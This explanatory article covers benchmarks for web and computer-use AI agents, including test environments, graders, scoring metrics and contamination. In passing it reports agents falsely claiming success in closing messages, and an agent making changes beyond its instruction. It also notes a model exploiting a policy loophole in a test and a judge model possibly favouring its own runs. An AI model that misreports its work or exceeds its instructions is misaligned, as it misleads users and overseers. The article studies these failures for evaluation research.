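# Benchmarks for AI Agents That Browse the Web and Operate Software

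## What is a web or computer-use agent, and what does a benchmark for one contain?

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in a browser, such as filling in forms, comparing products, changing account settings or placing an order for someone. A computer-use agent works across a whole computer and can also open spreadsheets, email programs and files. A person gives the agent an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent works through it step by step. Today's agents are usually built around a large language model, the kind of program that powers chatbots, and current models accept images as well as text.

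A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them, so that researchers can compare systems and track progress over time. Many benchmarks for language models consist of questions and answers, but a benchmark for agents must give the agent something to act on. Its designers typically have to provide a working website or computer, put it in a known state before every attempt, and inspect it afterwards.

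One small invented task serves as an example throughout: "Change the delivery address of order 1042 to the office, and change nothing else." The customer's account at an online shop has three open orders, numbered 1041, 1042 and 1043, all addressed to the customer's home. Its address book also has an entry called "Office".

### The loop of observation and action

A language model only produces output, so it needs other software, called a harness, to operate a computer. The harness shows the model the screen or page, gives it tools, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes the harness as "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". For testing purposes, an agent is the model and the harness together.

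In the order-1042 task, the loop starts when the harness sends the model the instruction and a screenshot of the shop's account page. The model returns an action, perhaps a click at the pixel coordinates of the link "My orders". The harness performs the click and sends back a new screenshot, which shows the list of orders. The model returns a click on order 1042, and the loop continues through the address menu to the "Save" button. It ends when the model returns a closing message instead of an action, or when the agent reaches its step limit.

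Current models often return several actions at once, such as a click on a search box, some typing and a request for a screenshot. This saves time, but the typed text goes into whatever field the click selected, so if the click misses, the actions after it go wrong too. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation for its Claude models instructs developers to run the actions in order, stop at the first failure and return an error for every action that did not run, so that the model can plan again.

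Sager, Meyer and colleagues, who reviewed 87 agents and 33 datasets in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2026), put the loop in mathematical form. At step *t* the computer is in a state *sₜ*, which includes every running process and stored file. The agent receives only an observation *oₜ*, for example a picture of the front window. It then draws an action *aₜ* from a policy π, a rule that gives each possible action a probability:

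*aₜ* ~ π( · | *oₜ*, *i*, *hₜ* )

Here *i* is the instruction and *hₜ* is the history of earlier observations and actions. An agent can alter something that never appears on its screen, because the state is larger than the observation. The policy usually involves chance, so the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on another. A long series of screenshots may not fit into the model's input, or may cost too much to process, so many harnesses keep the list of past actions but only the last screenshot or two. An agent that needs a detail from an earlier page may then no longer have it.

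Because of choices like these, a score reflects the model and harness together. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" for the prompts, tools and control logic around a model, and reports that the scaffold strongly affects both accuracy and cost. Anthropic's guide to building tests, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that hands out tasks, records the runs and adds up the grades. Here, "harness" without "evaluation" always means the agent's harness.

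### What the agent observes, and how it acts

A harness can present a web page to the model as page source, as an accessibility tree or as a screenshot. The page source is the HTML code from which the browser builds the page, and it is detailed and bulky. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 1,135 elements per page on the real websites it collected, and uses a small model to filter them before a larger model chooses an action. The accessibility tree is a shorter description of the same page, which browsers also supply to screen readers for blind users. In *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), each entry in the tree has a role, a text and some properties. For example, an entry might have the role "button" and the text "Save". A screenshot is an image of what a person would see.

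Sager and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents should work from screenshots because designers follow visual conventions fairly consistently, while the code behind a page may lack helpful labels and many Windows programs supply only an incomplete accessibility tree. Text-based agents did well on artificial pages with tidy code but badly on real sites, where image-based agents did better. The image-based agents also ran on different models, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

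Developers have not settled on one way to show a web page to an agent. According to Anthropic, page source is quick to work with but uses many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that developers pay for. Screenshots are slower but use fewer tokens. The company therefore tests whether its browser agent chooses the right form for each task. For example, the agent should use text to summarize a Wikipedia article and screenshots to find a laptop case on Amazon.

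Actions vary just as much. In the most human-like method, the model names a point on the screen and the harness clicks there. Alternatively, the harness numbers the elements of the page and the model picks a number, so that a command to click element 1582 presses "Add to Cart". Picking a number is easier than locating a point, but *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) points out that commands acting directly on elements can reach ones that are not visible, and that they cannot reproduce some mouse movements, such as certain drags. An agent that uses these commands may therefore find some tasks easier than a person would, and others impossible.

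An agent can also write code. OpenAI recommends this for work with loops or conditions, where a short script could correct two hundred addresses in the time it takes to click through one. Finally, the model can make a tool call, which is a request for a ready-made function such as "send email" or "create calendar event". One call can replace a long series of clicks, but a programmer usually has to write the function beforehand. Sager and colleagues regard most highly specific functions as shortcuts that help on narrow benchmarks. If the harness for the order-1042 task included a "change address" function, the agent would need only one call, and its success would be very weak evidence that it can navigate an online shop.

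### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark therefore has to specify much more than its questions. The order-1042 task needs all of the following.

| Part | What it settles | In the order-1042 task |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What the agent has to achieve | "Change the delivery address of order 1042 to the office, and change nothing else." |
| Starting environment | The condition of sites, accounts and files before the first step | A copy of the shop with the customer logged in, three open orders going to the home address, and "Office" in the address book |
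| Permitted tools | Which observations and actions the harness may offer | Screenshots, clicks, scrolling and typing, with no direct access to the shop's database |
| Step budget | The largest number of steps an agent may take | 20 steps |
| Grader | Who or what decides whether the agent did the task | A final-state check: a program confirms that order 1042 now has the office address and that every other order, address and setting is as before |
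| Metric | How results on single tasks become a score | Binary completion: the share of all tasks that the agent completed in full |

The step budget matters because agents can get stuck in loops, and Kapoor and colleagues note that a single attempt often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens.

One task in *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for desktop computers, is to update a bookkeeping sheet with recent transactions from a folder. A setup file downloads the sheet and pictures of the receipts onto a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset, and opens the sheet. The agent can use a mouse and keyboard, plus special actions for waiting, declaring the task done and declaring it impossible. In the original experiments it was limited to 15 steps. Afterwards a script fetches the saved sheet and compares particular cells with a correct version. Of the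 benchmark's 369 tasks, 30 are impossible, for instance because the software no longer has the necessary feature, and the agent earns credit on these by declaring them impossible. Each task took about one hour to set up and about two more to design the grading for.

Binary completion is not the only possible metric. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, a benchmark in which agents shop for products, gave credit for purchases that were nearly right:

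reward = type match × (matching features + matching options + 1 if the price is low enough) ÷ (requested features + requested options + 1)

The type match is a factor that lowers the reward when the product is of the wrong kind. Suppose the instruction asks for waterproof sneakers with soft soles, in black and blue, for under 90 dollars. An agent that buys sneakers with both features for under 90 dollars, but in red, earns (2 + 0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.75. Yao and colleagues reported both the average reward and the share of purchases that earned a full 1.

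Partial scoring and binary completion can give the same run very different scores. A partial score for the order-1042 task might award 0.2 for opening the right order, 0.5 for saving the office address and 0.3 for leaving everything else alone. An agent that redirects both order 1042 and order 1043 breaks an explicit instruction and sends a parcel to the wrong place. It would score 0.7 under partial scoring and 0 under binary completion.

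A benchmark of this kind tests capability, which is what a system can do under set conditions. Practical usefulness is the benefit a user gets from delegating real work, after accounting for money, waiting, checking and errors. An agent could therefore pass the order-1042 test every time and still be no help to a customer who can change the address faster alone.

### Why this differs from grading a written answer

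A grader can judge a written answer from the text alone, but an agent changes its environment, and its own account of what it did may be wrong. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of a run, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. The environment must also be restored to its starting state after each run, because once an agent has redirected order 1042 in the shop, the next agent has nothing to do.

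Early errors also affect later steps. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, pointed out that in tasks such as booking a flight, a single mistake can ruin the whole sequence. If the agent opens order 1041 by mistake, it can perform every remaining step perfectly and still redirect the wrong parcel. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot correct itself completes a 20-step task only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). This is a simplification, because real agents can notice a mistake and go back, but older results show the same effect. One of the models that Deng and colleagues tested in 2023 chose the right action at 52% of steps but completed only 5.2% of tasks without an error. Models have improved greatly since then, but developers have also moved on to longer tasks.

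A task can also have many valid routes. A customer can reach order 1042 through the order list, the search box or a link in the confirmation email. A grader that compared the agent's clicks with one recorded route would fail an agent for taking another, so Zhou and colleagues chose to check whether the result achieves the goal. This does not remove the problem entirely, because the designers still have to anticipate what a good result looks like. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking test and failed the test as written, though its solution was better for the customer.

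### From MiniWoB to OSWorld

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents carry out web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. It included MiniWoB, a collection of small web pages for practising basic skills such as clicking, typing and dragging, which Liu and colleagues extended a year later as MiniWoB++. WebShop (Yao and colleagues, 2022) was larger and had longer tasks. It is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions. An agent has to search, compare and backtrack across several pages, and a program scores each purchase.

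Two benchmarks followed in 2023. Mind2Web added variety, with 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. Each task comes with saved pages and a recording of how a person did it. WebArena added complete, working websites that researchers can run on their own machines, and 812 tasks that can involve several browser tabs.

OSWorld (2024) went beyond the browser to the whole desktop. Xie and colleagues included 101 tasks that require several applications, and many of their tasks start partway through a piece of work, with files already open. According to the OSWorld project site, its maintainers released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025 and a successor, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026.

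## Should the test use saved pages, copied websites or the live web?

For the order-1042 task, benchmark designers can save the pages a person saw while doing the task, run a working copy of a shop on their own machines, or send the agent to a real shop on the internet. Their choice determines which mistakes an agent can make and whether another team can repeat the test.

### Saved pages

Deng and colleagues collected the saved pages and recordings in Mind2Web from people they hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. At each step of the test, the agent sees one recorded page, the instruction and the earlier actions, and predicts the next action. A step counts as correct if the agent picks an acceptable element and the right operation, such as clicking it or typing particular text. A task counts as correct only if every step is correct.

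Suppose the person who recorded the order-1042 task clicked "My orders", opened order 1042, clicked "Change address", chose "Office" and clicked "Save". An agent might sensibly type "1042" into the shop's search box instead. Because the recording does not include that search, the grader marks the first step wrong and fails the whole task. The agent also could not continue, because nobody saved the search results page. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They accept equivalent elements on the same page, but that does not help an agent that takes a different route.

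An agent can lose points for even small differences from the recorded actions. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes an agent that lost points for clicking on a text field before typing, as most people do, because the recordings go straight to typing. It also lost points for selecting an element nested inside the expected one, although both did the same thing. The agent's developers had an interest in explaining away lost points, but both complaints follow from the way the scoring works.

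Tests on saved pages also can't show what would happen after a mistake. Deng and colleagues score each step separately and always supply the recorded history, whatever the agent did before. If the agent opens order 1041 at the second step, it fails that step but next sees the page for order 1042, so it can't notice the wrong number and go back. If its other four steps are right, it scores 80% on steps and zero on the task. These scores don't show whether it would have recovered in a real shop or redirected the wrong parcel.

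Saved pages make it easy to cover many websites, and they give every agent exactly the same input. Because Deng and colleagues had so many websites, they could hold some back entirely from training and test models on them, which would hardly have been possible with only four or five. The models' step scores were on average more than ten percentage points lower on the unfamiliar sites.

### Working copies of websites

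In WebArena, the agent can take any route because the websites work. Zhou and colleagues studied about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and chose four kinds of site: a shop, a discussion forum, a platform for software projects and a system for managing an online store. They built these from open-source software and filled them with data from real sites. The shop has about 90,000 products. WebArena also includes a map, an offline copy of Wikipedia and a few other tools.

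Each site runs in a Docker container, a package that holds the website's program and its database. Everyone who starts the same package therefore gets the same products, accounts and orders. A stored login signs the agent in as a particular user, such as a shopper with more than 35 past orders. When the agent buys or deletes something, only the database inside the container changes. The AI Alliance's benchmark registry describes the *WebArena Verified* containers as temporary and isolated, with no effect on real users' data. To reset a site, the tester deletes the container and starts a new one from the original package.

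A reset takes between a few seconds and a minute. One-minute resets for all 812 tasks would add about 13.5 hours if they ran one after another. Zhou and colleagues point out that many tasks only read information and don't need a reset. But if testers skip a necessary reset, an agent that does nothing can pass a final-state check because an earlier agent has already done the task.

A copied website stays the same only as long as someone maintains all its parts. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on an agent of the same name, notes that leftovers from earlier runs can affect later tasks in WebArena, and that the map needed manual repairs. The agent's developers also corrected 71 tasks with wrong labels, including one where the expected answer was 24 orders but the correct number was 21. *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 of WebArena's 812 tasks because its researchers could not download the necessary copy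 of Wikipedia.

When WebArena appeared in 2023, the best agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of 170 sampled tasks. Half of the students' failures came from misreading the request or from leaving an answer or task incomplete, so agents could score higher than the students did.

Agents have since closed most of that gap. In October 2026, the best WebArena result listed on Steel.dev, a website that tracks the results of browser agents, was still a February score of 74.3% by WebTactix, an agent running on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2. The site gives the count as 594 of 812 tasks, which is 73.2%. Either figure is close to the students' score. The result predates the strongest models of late 2026, so it is weak evidence of the best that agents can now do.

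*WebArena Verified* presents the corrected release of the same name, which keeps the original websites. Its developers audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired faulty grading. On the one agent they tested, this reduced false negatives (successes graded as failures) by about 11%. They also selected a harder subset of 137 tasks, which cuts the cost of a test by 83%. The documentation for the public release, from the software company ServiceNow, lists 258 tasks in the hard subset, so a score on "WebArena Verified Hard" needs a version number.

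The release also lets researchers rescore old runs without restarting the websites if they find a mistake in the grading. The agent's browser logs all its traffic with the website, and the grader uses this log and the agent's final answer. Avoiding a restart helps because the copied sites are large. The original software-project site alone takes up more than 100 gigabytes.

### Virtual machines for desktop tasks

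Desktop benchmarks such as OSWorld apply the same idea to a whole computer. Testers can save the state of a virtual machine as a snapshot, let the agent work, and then restore the snapshot. Any files the agent deleted are back, and the tester's own computer is unchanged.

The internet is harder to reset. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, a collection of results kept by a company that develops web agents, notes that eight tasks in OSWorld-Verified use Google Drive, which testers have to configure by hand. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports results from a subset of OSWorld 2.0 that works without internet access.

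### The live web

WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web test agents on live websites. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 sites, and Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 sites (Dong, Fu and colleagues, *WebRetriever*, 2026). The 2025 study that introduced Online-Mind2Web found that earlier tests had overstated the progress of web agents. Copying 136 complete websites would be impractical, and the copies would lack the pop-ups, advertisements and constant small changes of the originals.

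These changes make the results hard to repeat. A product goes out of stock, a museum changes its opening hours, or a company removes a page. The expected answer may then be wrong, or the task impossible. Testers can drop such tasks, but then two teams may report scores on different sets of tasks under the same name. Steel.dev warns that WebVoyager scores are unusually sensitive to changing and removed tasks. *Web$hell* used WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about live websites, but removed every question whose evidence had disappeared, which left 420.

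To limit the effect of changes to live websites on their benchmark of tasks that span several sites, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, avoided facts that change quickly and tested agents within about a week of preparing each task. They still expect scores to drift and recommend publishing the test date with every score. Dong and colleagues plan to replace each obsolete task with a new one of matching difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from before and after a replacement do not cover quite the same tasks.

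Many sites also try to keep automated visitors out, for example with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to distinguish people from programs. Xu and colleagues started with 139 popular websites and dropped 31 that blocked automated access or required a login, because they did not want to mistake a lack of access for a lack of ability. This is reasonable for a capability test, but a user who delegates a task also cares whether the agent can get into the site. Scores on the remaining sites may therefore overstate how often an agent would succeed on the web as a whole.

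Logins cause further trouble because accounts have a history. If many agents share a test account, each one finds the shopping baskets and settings that previous agents left behind. New accounts avoid this but lack the past orders and saved addresses that make a task realistic. With a copied website, designers can write this history into the database. MyPCBench, a desktop benchmark in Yutori's list, similarly supplies a user identity with a consistent history and accounts that are already logged in.

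Purchases are even harder to test on the live web. A live version of the order-1042 task would need a real order, and someone would have to change the address back before the parcel left the warehouse. Buying something costs money on every attempt, and a mistake can harm people outside the test. Xu and colleagues exclude real payments, private account data and actions with strong side effects, such as sending email. Tests on the live web therefore tend to leave out some of the tasks where a mistake would harm a user most.

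The live web is not necessarily harder for agents. According to Yutori, the best agent on Online-Mind2Web, Hark, had reached 97.7% by August 2026 when people judged the results. The benchmark is therefore close to saturation.

### Finding information and changing something

The choice depends as much on the type of task as on the type of website. ServiceNow's documentation sorts WebArena's tasks into retrieving information, changing data and navigating to a page. Retrieving information doesn't change the website, so testers can repeat those tasks on the live web. After a task that changes data, testers have to reset the website, so they usually need a copy of it.

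BrowseComp is a well-known benchmark for finding information. Its questions have short answers, but finding the evidence often takes a long search over many pages. OpenAI reports scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for its own older GPT-5.6 Sol. These differences are too small to show much about which model searches better.

Finding the right website is often only the start. Statistics offices and public registers hold much of their data behind filters and menus, and the page that opens first may show the wrong year or region. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SGR-BENCH*, call this "state-gated retrieval". Let *V*(*W*, *s*) be everything that website *W* shows when its filters and menus are in state *s*. The evidence *E* for the answer is missing in the starting state *s₀*. The agent has to find the website and a series of settings *s₁*, …, *sₖ*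 that together reveal the evidence:

*E* ⊆ *V*(*W*, *s₁*) ∪ … ∪ *V*(*W*, *sₖ*)

The settings can depend on each other, because the agent may need a result from one view to choose the next filter. The benchmark has 100 such tasks. Their instructions do not name the website, and the agent must answer each task with a table.

GPT-5.5 did best among the spring 2026 systems that Li and colleagues tested, scoring 66% on individual table entries but only about 43% on complete rows. (Both are F1 scores, which penalize missing entries as well as wrong ones.) The researchers also examined 156 failed runs by eight systems. In 37% of them, the agent ended up in the wrong part of the data, and in another 28% it applied the wrong criterion. Only 10% of the failures arose while the agent was assembling the final answer. An agent can copy a number correctly from an official website and still be wrong because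 the number is for another year or region.

These scores depend partly on how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. They tested candidate tasks on a model with web search and kept those on which it made some progress but did not fully succeed. The breakdown of failures is therefore more informative than the fact that no system scored above 66%.

### More websites and longer routes

WebRetriever covers many more websites. Dong and colleagues wrote 1,550 tasks for 800 live sites, from popular consumer pages to specialist sources for finance and industry. In the first part, the agent only has to reach the right page. In the second, it also receives a manual for the website. In the third, which has 100 tasks, it must find the page and extract the correct information.

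In the third part, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the agents tested, reached the right page in 43% of tasks but gave the right answer in only 21%. The model dates from 2025, so these figures are out of date as a measure of ability, but the gap between them is still a good reason not to count reaching the right page as success.

On the tasks from the first part, the manuals raised Gemini's success rate from 40.9% to 49.2%, a smaller gain than one might expect. Language models had written these manuals from successful runs of the benchmark's own tasks, so the agent was reading something close to directions for its task. An ordinary help page might well have helped less.

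CAP adds tasks that span several websites. To choose a laptop, for instance, an agent might filter models at one shop, compare stock at two others and watch video reviews on YouTube. CAP's 420 tasks cover 108 sites, and the average task involves three. They also include about seven awkward actions, such as dragging a map, and four things the agent has to recognize by sight, such as a trend in a chart.

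Xu and colleagues used language models to generate most of this material. An agent first explored each website and listed its functions, and a model then combined functions from different sites into possible tasks. People reviewed the 600 proposals and accepted 512 for further work. Generating tasks this way makes it much easier to add new websites, but a generated task may contain more requirements than a real user would think of.

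A low score for complete success on CAP may reflect a long checklist more than an inability to use websites. Twelve computer science students, given an hour per task, fully completed only 10% of the tasks. Xu and colleagues found that the students usually failed because they missed one requirement in a long list. The best agent in late 2025, Manus, completed 8%. Partial scores separate the systems better. The students averaged 35%, Manus 23%, and Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity, 48%.

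### Answers in the training data

A benchmark's tasks or answers may appear in a model's training data, a problem known as data contamination. The model's score then partly measures memory. For instance, one WebArena task is to name the customer with the most cancelled orders, and Zhou and colleagues printed the answer in their paper. A model trained on the paper could give the right name without opening the shop's website.

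Repeatable tests are especially vulnerable to memorization, because a frozen website keeps the same answers for years. On the live web, some answers expire before a model can learn them, but an agent with internet access may be able to look up a published answer during the test. Tasks that change something, such as the address on a shop account, are safer in one respect, because a model that remembers how to reach the address menu still has to carry out the steps. Even so, its score would be weak evidence of how it handles an unfamiliar shop.

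Secrecy helps somewhat. Xu and colleagues published 192 of CAP's tasks and kept 228 private, and they run the private test themselves. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard encrypts the records of runs that visitors can download from its *Online Mind2Web* page, which makes solutions less likely to end up in training data by accident. However, outsiders cannot check a private test's tasks for mistakes like those in WebArena.

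| Environment | Realism | Repeatability | Cost | Exposure of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved pages (Mind2Web) | Real pages from many sites, but only the recorded route works | Very high | Low once people have recorded the tasks | High if the recordings are public |
| Copied websites (WebArena) | Working sites, but only a few | High with proper resets | Large downloads, hosting and repairs | High, because answers stay the same |
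| Virtual machines (OSWorld) | Real programs and files, but limited use of the internet | High with snapshots | Computing power and hours of preparation per task | High if tasks and solutions are public |
| Live web (Online-Mind2Web, CAP) | Highest, but without many logins and purchases | Low, because pages change | No hosting, but constant checking of tasks | Lower if answers change or tasks stay private |

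None of the rows include the price of running the model. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one run of Online-Mind2Web with GPT-5 cost about $171, or 57 cents per task.

For the order-1042 task, a copied shop is the best choice because the tester can inspect the database afterwards and restore the old address. But passing there shows only that the agent can use that shop. *WebArena-Pro*, a newer benchmark of 300 tasks, partly addresses this weakness with a wider range of copied applications and with tasks that involve audio and video. Researchers still need the live web to test whether an agent can use shops that nobody has copied.

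## How does a grader decide that a task was done, and how often is it wrong?

When an agent stops working on the order-1042 task, a grader has to decide whether it succeeded. The grader can accept a run in which the agent did not do the task (a false pass) or reject one in which it did (a false fail). Both errors are common enough to move published scores by several points, and sometimes by twenty or more.

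### Four graders for order 1042

The simplest method is answer matching, in which a program compares the agent's final message with an expected text. This suits questions such as "Where is order 1042 going?", but it can still misgrade the answer. If the program requires an exact match, it rejects a correct answer that has an extra word, and if it looks for the expected text anywhere in the message, it accepts an agent that lists every address in the account. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this second weakness in WebArena. Answer matching is nearly worthless for tasks that change something, because the message contains only the agent's own account of what it did.

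A final-state check inspects the shop's database instead. If *D₀* is the database before the run and *D₁* the database afterwards, the agent passes when

*D₁* = *D₀*, except that the delivery address of order 1042 is now the office.

The designer has to exempt some fields from the comparison. The shop may record every login and the time of every change, so a completely strict comparison would fail all agents. The designer also has to decide how the program recognizes the office address. If the program looks for the number of the "Office" entry in the address book, it wrongly fails an agent that types the same address by hand, because that agent's order carries no entry number.

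Zhu and colleagues recommend that a state check accept every end state a successful agent could produce, also cover things that should stay the same, and require a change too specific to happen by accident.

A grader can give partial credit by assigning weights to checkpoints, such as 0.2 for the right order, 0.5 for the office address and 0.3 for changing nothing else. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the strongest agent earned 54.8% of the partial credit but fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

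A model judge is a language model that receives the instruction, the agent's actions and some screenshots, and decides whether the agent did the task. Testers don't have to write a separate checking program for each task, and they can grade tasks on live websites, whose databases they cannot read.

The table shows how these graders might treat four runs. The state check and the checkpoints both look for the entry number, and answer matching looks for a message that the address has changed.

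| What the agent did | Task done? | Answer matching | Final-state check | Checkpoints | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "Office" and saved | Yes | Pass | Pass | 1.0 | Pass |
| Typed the office address by hand and saved | Yes | Pass | Fail (a false fail) | 0.5 | Pass |
| Redirected both 1042 and 1043 | No | Pass (a false pass) | Fail | 0.7 | Pass if it overlooks order 1043 |
| Chose "Office", never clicked "Save", reported success | No | Pass (a false pass) | Fail | 0.5 | Pass if it relies on the agent's report |

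Partial credit does not fix a faulty check. The agent that typed the address and the agent that never saved it both earn 0.5, although only one sent the parcel to the right place.

### Screenshots and stored data

The unsaved address is a typical problem for judges that work from screenshots, because a screen can show edited text while the file on the disk is unchanged. A program can also miss evidence, for example if it looks in the wrong folder. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems on new runs in OSWorld. A model judge working from the recorded run passed 27.9% of the runs that OSWorld's own programs had failed. Checking programs that a model had written for each task passed 25.9% of those runs. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the figures were 15.4% and 16.9%.

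Sun and colleagues' own method lets a model inspect the computer after the run by opening files, querying databases and taking new screenshots. The model must not accept the agent's report as sufficient evidence. This roughly halved the false-pass rates, to 13.9% on OSWorld and 7.7% on AndroidWorld. The method also gave no verdict on about a fifth of the runs, which the comparison counted as fails. The benchmarks' official programs served as the reference, so some of the "false passes" may be runs that those programs wrongly failed.

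*OpenComputer* (2026) instead compared graders with human verdicts. On 120 completed runs, hand-written checking programs agreed with the human verdict 113 times and a model judge agreed 95 times, although both used the same checklist. The gap was much smaller on individual checklist items, with 97.3% agreement for the programs and 92.2% for the judge, but one wrong item can reverse the verdict on a task. The judge often had only part of a terminal window as evidence and had to guess the rest. The comparison used the final versions of the programs, so first drafts would probably do worse.

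When designers can inspect the stored data, then, a carefully written program is usually the better grader, provided they have foreseen every acceptable result.

### Grading by subgoal

A final-state check cannot distinguish an agent that failed at the first step from one that failed at the last, because neither left the right result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades intermediate subgoals as well. It has 305 desktop tasks with 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and the agent has to complete earlier subgoals before it can attempt later ones. For order 1042, the subgoals might be to open the order list, open the right order, open the address menu, choose "Office" and save.

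A language model divided each task into subgoals, and people corrected the result. For each step of the recorded runs, people then noted which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. This took 5 to 20 hours per task and more than 5,000 hours in total.

People can't label the runs of every new agent, so Wang and colleagues use GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge. It agreed with the human labels on whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for a second person. Judging the whole set of labelled runs cost about $250. The judge was much worse at recognizing impossible subgoals, marking 5.1% of its cases as impossible where people had marked 15.3%. People therefore decide which subgoals count in the published scores.

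The main score is still the share of tasks completed, and a task counts only if the agent completed every feasible subgoal. The older Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 77.7%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 75.7%. The top Opus model on OSWorld scored 83.4%. The lower scores do not show that grading by subgoal is stricter, because the tasks are different. They involve 3.45 applications on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on unusual versions of Linux.

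Opus 5 fully completed slightly more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it completed only 85.6% of the feasible subgoals, compared with 93.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One possible reason is that an agent that gets stuck early also misses all the later subgoals, so its partial score depends on where it fails.

Another possible reason is that the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is biased. Wang and colleagues worried that it might favor its own runs, and were reassured when its scores ranked it behind four other models on completed tasks. But on completed subgoals, the three GPT-5.6 models take the top three places. They may simply be good at the tasks, but the subgoal ranking makes bias harder to rule out than the task scores suggest.

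Subgoals are most useful for finding out what went wrong. MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, often missed the button it was aiming for, so only 39% of its clicks made progress toward a subgoal, compared with 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 steps in a row on irrelevant actions, and a final-state check would have recorded a success without showing those steps.

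Lists of criteria can also be faulty. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, found that models asked to write such lists often add requirements the user never stated. For order 1042, a model might require the agent to check for a confirmation email. Criteria can also overlap, so that an agent that opens order 1041 by mistake loses points three times, for the wrong order, the wrong address menu, and saving. Rosset and colleagues have the model write the list before it receives the agent's run, because otherwise it tends to tailor the criteria to what the agent did.

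They also grade the agent's conduct separately from the outcome. An agent that finds the right product but then reaches a login page it has no password for can earn full marks for conduct, but it still fails on the outcome because the user has not received the product.

### Validating a model judge against people

To validate a model judge, researchers have people grade the same runs and compare the verdicts. A well-known example is WebJudge, which Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, developed together with the live-web benchmark Online-Mind2Web. Some earlier judges examined only the last screenshot and missed what had happened before. Others received every screenshot, which could be more than a hundred, and did worse as runs got longer. WebJudge works in three stages:

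1. A model reads the instruction and lists its key requirements. For order 1042, these would be the right order, the office address and no other changes.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. It decides between success and failure from the instruction, the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge ignores the agent's closing message, because Xue and colleagues found that these messages often contained false claims.

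WebJudge, an automatic grader that uses a language model, was tested on runs by six agents. At least two people graded each run, and a third settled any disagreement. With OpenAI's o4-mini as its model, WebJudge agreed with the human verdict in 85.7% of cases on average. The success rate it gave each agent differed from the human one by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

WebJudge's success rates look more accurate than its verdicts on individual runs because false passes and false fails partly cancel out. For OpenAI's agent Operator, people counted 184 successes in 300 tasks (61.3%) and WebJudge counted 175 (58.3%), but they disagreed on about 49 runs. Since false fails outnumbered false passes by 9, there were about 29 false fails and 20 false passes. For Anthropic's agent with Claude 3.7, the same calculation gives about 40 false fails and 13 false passes. Fewer of these errors cancelled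 out, so WebJudge reported a success rate of 47.3%, compared with the 56.3% that people found.

Xue and colleagues also used their human verdicts to check earlier claims about web agents. Some developers had reported success rates close to 90% on the older benchmark WebVoyager. On Online-Mind2Web, Operator succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, Claude 3.7 on 56.3%, and the other four agents on between 28% and 31%. Among those four, SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, did slightly better than the three newer ones.

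This is partly because WebVoyager's tasks were easy. An agent that only typed a query into Google and opened one of the results solved 51% of a sample of them, compared with 22% on Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's judge was also lenient, because it relied on the agent's final answer and often accepted it as correct. The re-test changed both the tasks and the grading, so it does not show how much each contributed. The agents it tested are also long out of date, and Online-Mind2Web is now nearly saturated.

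Rosset and colleagues isolated the effect of grading by applying two judges to the same runs of an agent running on GPT-5. The agent's success rate was 90.6% under WebVoyager's judge and 71.0% under their own judge, the Universal Verifier.

They also compared several judges with human verdicts on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small model from Microsoft. The figures below are percentages. The false-pass rate is the share of real failures the judge accepted, and the false-fail rate is the share of real successes it rejected.

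| Judge | False passes, 140 runs on WebTailBench | False fails, same runs | False passes, 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web | False fails, same runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
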